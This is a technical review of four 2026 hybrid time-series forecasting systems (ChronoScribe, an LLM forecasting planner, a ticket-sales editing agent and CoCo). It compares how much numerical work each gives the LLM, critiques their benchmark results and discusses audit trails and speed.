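In a hybrid system, a numerical model produces the long runs of values that LLMs tend to miscount. The LLM can still influence the forecast, and four systems from 2026 differ in how much of the numerical work they give it. In ChronoScribe, the LLM chooses only how much history the numerical model receives. In a forecasting planner, it selects among the numerical model's forecasts, and in a system from the travel company Trip.com, it edits a finished forecast. In CoCo, it writes a whole forecast, which the numerical model receives as an extra input.

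### ChronoScribe: choosing the history

*ChronoScribe* (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for people who ask for forecasts in ordinary language. For example, the grid operator might ask for next week's demand and a description of the trend. A fine-tuned LLM, Qwen3.5-9B, receives the request and a summary of the history, which includes basic statistics, the recent values and an evenly spaced sample of the rest. It outputs a short instruction in a fixed format, giving a route (answer in words or run a forecast) and the number of past values to use. Fixed rules check the instruction and substitute a default if it is unreadable. The horizon comes from the task, so the LLM cannot change it.

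Chronos-2 then produces the forecast. Ordinary code extracts its start, end, mean, extremes, trend and uncertainty range, and the LLM writes a reply from these facts. The design resembles Dai and colleagues' controller and solver, but without their perceiver. If the request mentions a heatwave, the LLM can act on this only by choosing a different length of history, and Chronos-2 still has no information about the heat.

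The test had 460 requests, all in Chinese, with 20 for each of 23 abilities. These are some of the forecasting errors:

| Forecaster | Percentage error | MASE | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoScribe | 25.5 | 4.20 | 1.13 |
| Best of 11 direct LLMs on each measure | 50.9 | 11.43 | 2.87 |
| TimesFM | 69.7 | 16.12 | 7.59 |
| MOMENT | 77.2 | 16.70 | 7.85 |
| Moirai | 78.0 | 16.78 | 8.12 |

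Across five error measures, the best direct LLM's error was 2.0 to 2.7 times ChronoScribe's. Jiao and colleagues take this as support for having a TSFM do the numerical forecasting.

The last three rows of the table make that hard to accept. On four of the five measures, all three TSFMs did worse than all 11 LLMs, and Jiao and colleagues do not explain why. On GIFT-Eval, recent versions of TimesFM and Moirai came within 7% of Chronos-2, but in this table TimesFM's mean absolute error was almost seven times that of ChronoScribe, whose forecasts come from Chronos-2. Older versions might explain part of this gap, but a fault in how the benchmark ran or scored the models seems more likely, and it could have affected the LLMs too.

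The other scores are odd too. The three TSFMs cannot take instructions, yet they scored about 64 out of 100 for following them, while ChronoScribe scored 59. Chronos-2 by itself scored 35.3 overall, well below Moirai's 47.3.

The sample is also small, at most 200 forecasts per run, because only ten of the 23 abilities concern forecasting. A few very large errors can therefore double an average. If an LLM matches Chronos-2 with an error of 1 on 19 forecasts but has an error of 21 on one more, its average is 2.0. Percentage error has an upper limit, so very large errors explain less of the doubling in that metric. On GIFT-Eval-CTX, whose selection of windows favoured LLMs, GPT-5.6 Sol's relative error without context was 20% higher than Chronos-2's. In the ChronoScribe test, GPT-5.6 Sol's MASE was more than three times ChronoScribe's. The 20% figure is probably too low, but this evidence is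 too weak to establish a factor of two or more.

Even when the LLM plays no part in producing the forecast values, its reply can misstate them. Jiao and colleagues checked 230 claims in 100 replies against the Chronos-2 forecasts, and 87.4% agreed. Among claims that stated a number, 79.6% agreed, even though the check allowed an error of 15%. An operator who reads only the reply will therefore sometimes get a number that Chronos-2 did not produce.

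### Searching among a numerical model's forecasts

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as Forecasting Planner*, found a way for text to affect the forecast while every value still comes from a TSFM. Neither model needs any training. The planner divides the horizon into up to eight windows and builds a forecast as follows:

1. The TSFM generates eight possible continuations for the next window.
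2. An LLM, in the role of Ranker, decides whether the text is relevant to that window. If it is, the LLM puts the continuations in order. If not, the planner picks one at random.
3. The TSFM extends the chosen continuation to the end of the horizon.
4. The LLM, now in the role of Judge, scores the complete forecast from 0 to 9 for how well it fits the text.

The planner repeats this 64 times and uses earlier scores to decide which branches to extend. This is Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. Eight choices in each of eight windows allow 16.8 million forecasts, so the planner can examine only a tiny fraction of them.

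Where the text is relevant, the planner picks the continuation $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + 1.25\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the continuation's average score so far, or zero if the planner has not tried it, and $n(a)$ is the number of times the planner has tried it. $N$ is the total number of tries across all eight continuations, or 1 before the first try. The weight $\pi(a)$ comes from the ranking and is 63% for the top continuation, 23% for the second and 9% for the third.

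As published, this formula allows very little exploration. After 63 tries, an untried second choice has a value of only 1.25 × 0.23 × √63 ≈ 2.3. If the top-ranked continuation averages 5 out of 9, the planner will never try another at that point. Unless the software rescales the scores or spreads out its eight parallel searches by some other rule, the first ranking largely determines the outcome. The results fit this reading. On Context is Key, with Chronos as the TSFM, removing the ranking raised the error from 0.260 to 0.284, while replacing the tree search with independent samples raised it only to 0.269.

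Nguyen and colleagues tested four small LLMs with two TSFMs on two benchmarks, and the planner matched or beat the TSFM alone in all 16 combinations. The gains on Context is Key were small. With Qwen2.5-7B, the error fell from 0.274 to 0.260 for Chronos and from 0.254 to 0.245 for TimesFM. The same LLM had a lower error, 0.220, when it reasoned step by step and wrote the values itself. The other three LLMs did much worse than the TSFMs when they wrote the values, so the planner's advantage is that its accuracy depends less on the choice of LLM.

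The planner can only return futures that the TSFM generates. If one Chronos sample in a hundred contained a surge like the one in the invented heatwave from Context is Key, a set of eight would include one only 8% of the time. This restriction also limits the damage from bad text. When Nguyen and colleagues mixed sentences from unrelated tasks into the text, the planner's error rose by about 2%, while the error of direct LLM forecasts rose by about 20%, or 29% with step-by-step reasoning.

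The planner's largest reported gain is on Time-MMD, a set of real series with written reports, where it cut Chronos's squared error by 60%, from 1.883 to 0.744. Much of this may have nothing to do with the text. For the baseline, Nguyen and colleagues used a single random Chronos forecast, while the planner took its five best-rated forecasts and returned the one closest to the centre of all 64. Suppose the outcome $y$ and a random forecast $\hat{y}$ are independent draws from the same distribution, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Then

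$$\mathbb{E}[(y - \hat{y})^2] = 2\sigma^2 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \mathbb{E}[(y - \mu)^2] = \sigma^2$$

Forecasting the centre therefore halves the squared error without any LLM. A fairer baseline would be the forecast closest to the centre, chosen without the Judge's scores. With TimesFM, the gain on Time-MMD was about 11%. The result improved slightly when Nguyen and colleagues removed the ranking.

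### Editing a finished forecast

The system in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* gives the LLM more power by letting it change forecast values. The system keeps a table with columns for the date, the actual value, a baseline forecast from TimesFM and the final forecast. The LLM agent can edit only the final forecast. It may multiply, add to or cap the values over a range of dates, or replace the values on particular days. Each edit must include evidence and a confidence level, and the system rejects edits outside the forecast period. If the period contains several events, a separate LLM call proposes the edits for each event.

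For New Year 2026, the agent looked up the same holiday a year earlier. Ticket sales were 808 on 1 January 2025 and 1,337 on the next day, a normal working day, which is a ratio of 0.60. The agent multiplied the baseline of 1,012.5 for 1 January 2026 by this ratio to get 607.5. For the Spring Festival, which follows the lunar calendar, it replaced the baseline with the previous year's festival values, scaled to the current level of sales.

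The case studies all use daily ticket sales on one air route in China. These are the mean absolute errors for a 126-day forecast from the end of 2025:

| Period | TimesFM | Prophet | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Year | 304 | 241 | 28 |
| Spring Festival | 743 | 509 | 89 |
| Qingming Festival | 324 | 199 | 169 |
| Labour Day | 516 | 188 | 59 |
| Whole period | 260 | 183 | 186 |

Prophet is a statistical model that received the holiday dates. The agent had a much lower error than Prophet on three of the four holidays but a slightly higher one overall. The table implies that this is because the agent improved TimesFM's forecast on the holidays but not on other days, when TimesFM was less accurate than Prophet. The holidays cover 20 days, and on the other 106 the average error works out at about 205 for the agent, 204 for TimesFM and 153 for Prophet. Editing Prophet's forecast instead might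 have given a better result than either the agent or Prophet alone.

The holiday gains come from finding last year's holiday and reusing its values. A short script with a lunar calendar could do the same for known holidays, but the study has no such baseline. The LLM would be more useful for events that follow no fixed rule, such as a strike or a rival airline's sale, but these cases do not include any.

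### What happens when people edit forecasts

Companies have worked this way for decades. In supply-chain firms, software usually produces the first forecast and planners then adjust it for exceptional circumstances, according to *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009). Fildes and colleagues found that upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy and more often went in the wrong direction, which they took as a sign of optimism. In an earlier working paper, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) had found that planners used good news about demand far less effectively than bad news.

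All four holiday edits in the ticket-sales study lowered the forecast, so they test the agent only on downward adjustments, where people also do better. The one experiment with evidence pointing upwards gave mixed results. After each of two ordinary weeks, the agent stored the ratio of actual sales to the baseline (1.025, then 1.181). Access to this memory slightly raised the error in the second week, from 172 to 176, and lowered it in the third, from 93 to 60.

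It is unclear whether LLMs share the planners' optimism, but they have made similar mistakes. Some of the revisions that Wang and colleagues studied went in the right direction but much too far. An operator who keeps a log of past edits can make a simple correction. If edits that added 100 tickets have preceded an average rise of only 40, the operator can multiply the next edit by 0.4. Fildes and colleagues likewise built models to remove the planners' biases.

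### CoCo: an LLM forecast as a covariate

In *TSFM Meets LLM*, Ram, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) have an LLM write a complete forecast, but Chronos-2 produces the final values. Their system is called CoCo, short for "context as covariates". A small LLM, Qwen3-4B, receives the history and the text from the latest 16 time steps, then writes five forecasts. Chronos-2 receives the median of the five as one covariate and a measure of their disagreement as another.

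Chronos-2 needs a covariate's past values, but a new LLM forecast has no past. Ram and colleagues construct one from the real series. If the history ends at time $T$ and $m$ is the LLM's median forecast for $h$ steps, the covariate is

$$M_i = \begin{cases} x_{i+1} + \epsilon_{i+1} & i < T \\ m_{i+1} & T \le i < T + h \end{cases}$$

and the final position repeats the last forecast. The random noise $\epsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.05 on normalised data. At every past step, the covariate therefore looks like an excellent forecast of the next value.

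The disagreement covariate is close to zero in the past. In the future it is the variance of the five forecasts divided by the variance of the history. Suppose the history is the second day of the electricity example, with values of 22, 32, 40 and 26, and the LLM's five forecasts for the next afternoon are 41, 44, 45, 46 and 49. Their variance is 6.8 and the history's is 46, so the disagreement is 0.15. With invented values for the other blocks and the noise left out, Chronos-2 would receive:

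| | Night 2 | Morning 2 | Afternoon 2 | Evening 2 | Night 3 | Morning 3 | Afternoon 3 | Evening 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 22 | 32 | 40 | 26 | – | – | – | – |
| LLM forecast | 32 | 40 | 26 | 24 | 36 | 45 | 28 | 28 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0 |

Each forecast appears one step early, so the 45 for the afternoon is in the morning column. This is an odd choice, because Ghoroghchian and colleagues found that Chronos-2 makes poor use of covariates that lead the target. Placing each forecast at the time it predicts might work better and would be easy to test.

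Training has two stages. In the first, Chronos-2 stays fixed and the LLM learns to write forecasts that help it. For each prompt the LLM writes eight forecasts, and each earns the reward

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + E_{\text{with}} / E_{\text{without}}}$$

where the two errors are those of Chronos-2 with and without the LLM's forecast. If the forecast halves an error of 4 to 2, the reward is 0.67. If it changes nothing, the reward is 0.5, and if it doubles the error, the reward is 0.33. Training then makes the forecasts with above-average rewards more likely. This method is called group relative policy optimisation, and here it rewards the LLM for improving the final forecast, whatever the accuracy of its own.

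In the second stage, the LLM stays fixed while Chronos-2 learns how much to rely on the two covariates. This stage matters because the constructed past makes the LLM look almost perfect. In one comparison on 38 tests, adding both covariates from an untrained LLM to an untrained Chronos-2 raised its error from 0.980 to 1.110. With both models trained, the error was 0.947.

Most of the training text is artificial. Another LLM wrote comments for nearly 37,000 real series, mostly official statistics, with the later values in view. The test text is real and consists mainly of news and reports about share prices, commodities and economic statistics. The next table gives the mean absolute error over 30 datasets in 95 settings, on normalised data:

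| Forecaster | Error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with text | 0.836 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.745 |
| Average of TimesFM-2.5 and GPT-4o | 0.742 |
| Chronos-2, further trained on numbers alone | 0.738 |
| TiRex | 0.735 |
| CoCo | 0.719 |

CoCo's error was 14% lower than GPT-4o's, but only 3.5% lower than Chronos-2's and 2.2% lower than TiRex's. It beat TiRex in 60 of the 95 settings. Extra numerical training accounts for about a quarter of the improvement over Chronos-2 in this table, and for nearly two thirds in the 38 tests above.

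GPT-4o is also an old model. Ram and colleagues tried GPT-5 on 30 of the settings, with data from 2024 onwards. Its error was 0.638, compared with 0.623 for CoCo. Their group averages for the same settings combine to 0.650 for Chronos-2 and 0.639 for TiRex. GPT-5, forecasting directly with news, was therefore slightly more accurate than Chronos-2 without news, although GPT-5's training data may include some of the earlier outcomes.

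### Text that misleads and text that settles the matter

CoCo improves forecasts only when the text is helpful. Ram and colleagues tested this by pairing 1,000 artificial cases with two kinds of text, one describing the true trend and the other its opposite. Chronos-2, given further training but no text, had an error of 2.929. CoCo's error was 2.802 with true text and 3.025 with misleading text. The disagreement covariate does little to prevent this harm, because five forecasts based on the same false report can agree closely. On real data, CoCo also did worse than Chronos-2 where the text was unhelpful, most of all where the LLM's forecasts agreed.

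True text lowers the error by 0.127 and misleading text raises it by 0.096, so as a rough estimate, CoCo reduces the average error as long as fewer than 57% of the texts mislead. That is a generous margin if most reports are honest but sometimes wrong. It would not reassure an operator who cares mainly about the worst cases, or one whose text comes from people with a stake in the forecast.

Context is Key, where reliable text often fixes most of the answer, shows the opposite failure.

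| Forecaster | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.265 |
| CoCo, with reasoning | 0.256 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B alone, with reasoning | 0.189 |
| CoCo's trained Qwen3-4B alone, without reasoning | 0.301 |
| CoCo's trained Qwen3-4B alone, with reasoning | 0.161 |

The full hybrid, CoCo, did far worse than the LLM inside it. CoCo passes the LLM's median forecast to Chronos-2, but Chronos-2 made little use of it, and the final forecast closed only about 9% of the gap between Chronos-2's score and the LLM's. On tasks whose text gave facts about the future, the LLM scored 0.090, CoCo 0.281 and Chronos-2 0.293.

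Ram and colleagues say they designed CoCo for cases in which the text and the history each contain part of the answer. That is a fair defence of CoCo, but it does not justify a rule that an LLM should never write the forecast values. A 4-billion-parameter LLM did better by itself than with a numerical model making the final forecast when the horizon was short and the text nearly stated the outcome.

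### Matching the design to the text

The operator's choice therefore depends mainly on the text. This is what each design can do in four situations:

| Text | ChronoScribe | Planner | Editing agent | CoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Runs Chronos-2 | Samples from the TSFM as usual | Leaves the baseline alone | Adds an LLM forecast of doubtful value |
| Reliable but incomplete | Can change only the history length | Helps if the TSFM generates a suitable future | Helps if a past event gives the size of the effect | Helps most here |
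| Doubtful | Keeps it out of the values | Limits the damage | Needs a person to approve edits | Can do worse than Chronos-2 |
| Fixes the answer | Cannot use it | Usually cannot reach the answer | Can write the values in directly | Loses most of it |

When there is no text, a TSFM alone is the sensible choice, with an LLM like ChronoScribe's in front of it if users want to ask in words. When the text may be unreliable, the planner is the safest design that still uses it. When the text determines the answer, the LLM should edit the forecast or write it, preferably with code for the arithmetic, as in MoiraiAgent. None of the four systems reliably detects which of these situations it is in. Ram and colleagues suggest checking how well earlier texts predicted the series, which would at least identify a source that is usually wrong.

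A system can restrict what the LLM writes without restricting what it reads, but ChronoScribe and the planner both shorten long histories before the LLM receives them. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) tested LLMs on multiple-choice questions about series. gpt-oss-120b answered 65.3% correctly when it had the raw values, 70.4% when it could only analyse them with code, and 78.0% with both. The task was not forecasting, but an LLM that chooses a history length or ranks continuations has to answer similar questions.

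Some designs are too slow for large jobs. On one modern graphics processor, Chronos-2 took 11 milliseconds per forecast and CoCo took 280. The planner made 105 to 111 LLM calls per forecast and took 81 to 121 seconds on two older processors. For a shop with 100,000 products, forecasting every product once would take about 19 minutes with Chronos-2, 8 hours with CoCo and, at 98 seconds per forecast, 113 days with the planner. The grid operator needs only a few forecasts a day and could use any of them.

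The editing agent leaves the most useful record. An auditor can recover the baseline, find the edit that lowered the forecast for 1 January by 40% and check the sales figures behind it. The confidence levels deserve less trust, because the agent assigns them by a rule (0.9 for two strong pieces of evidence, 0.7 for one) rather than by how often such edits succeeded. ChronoScribe's values are easy to trace to Chronos-2, though the written reply needs checking. The planner's values also come from a TSFM, but an auditor would have to go through dozens of rankings and scores to see why it chose one future over another. With CoCo, an auditor can run Chronos-2 again without the covariates and measure how much they changed each value, but has no record of why Chronos-2 weighted the LLM's forecast as it did.
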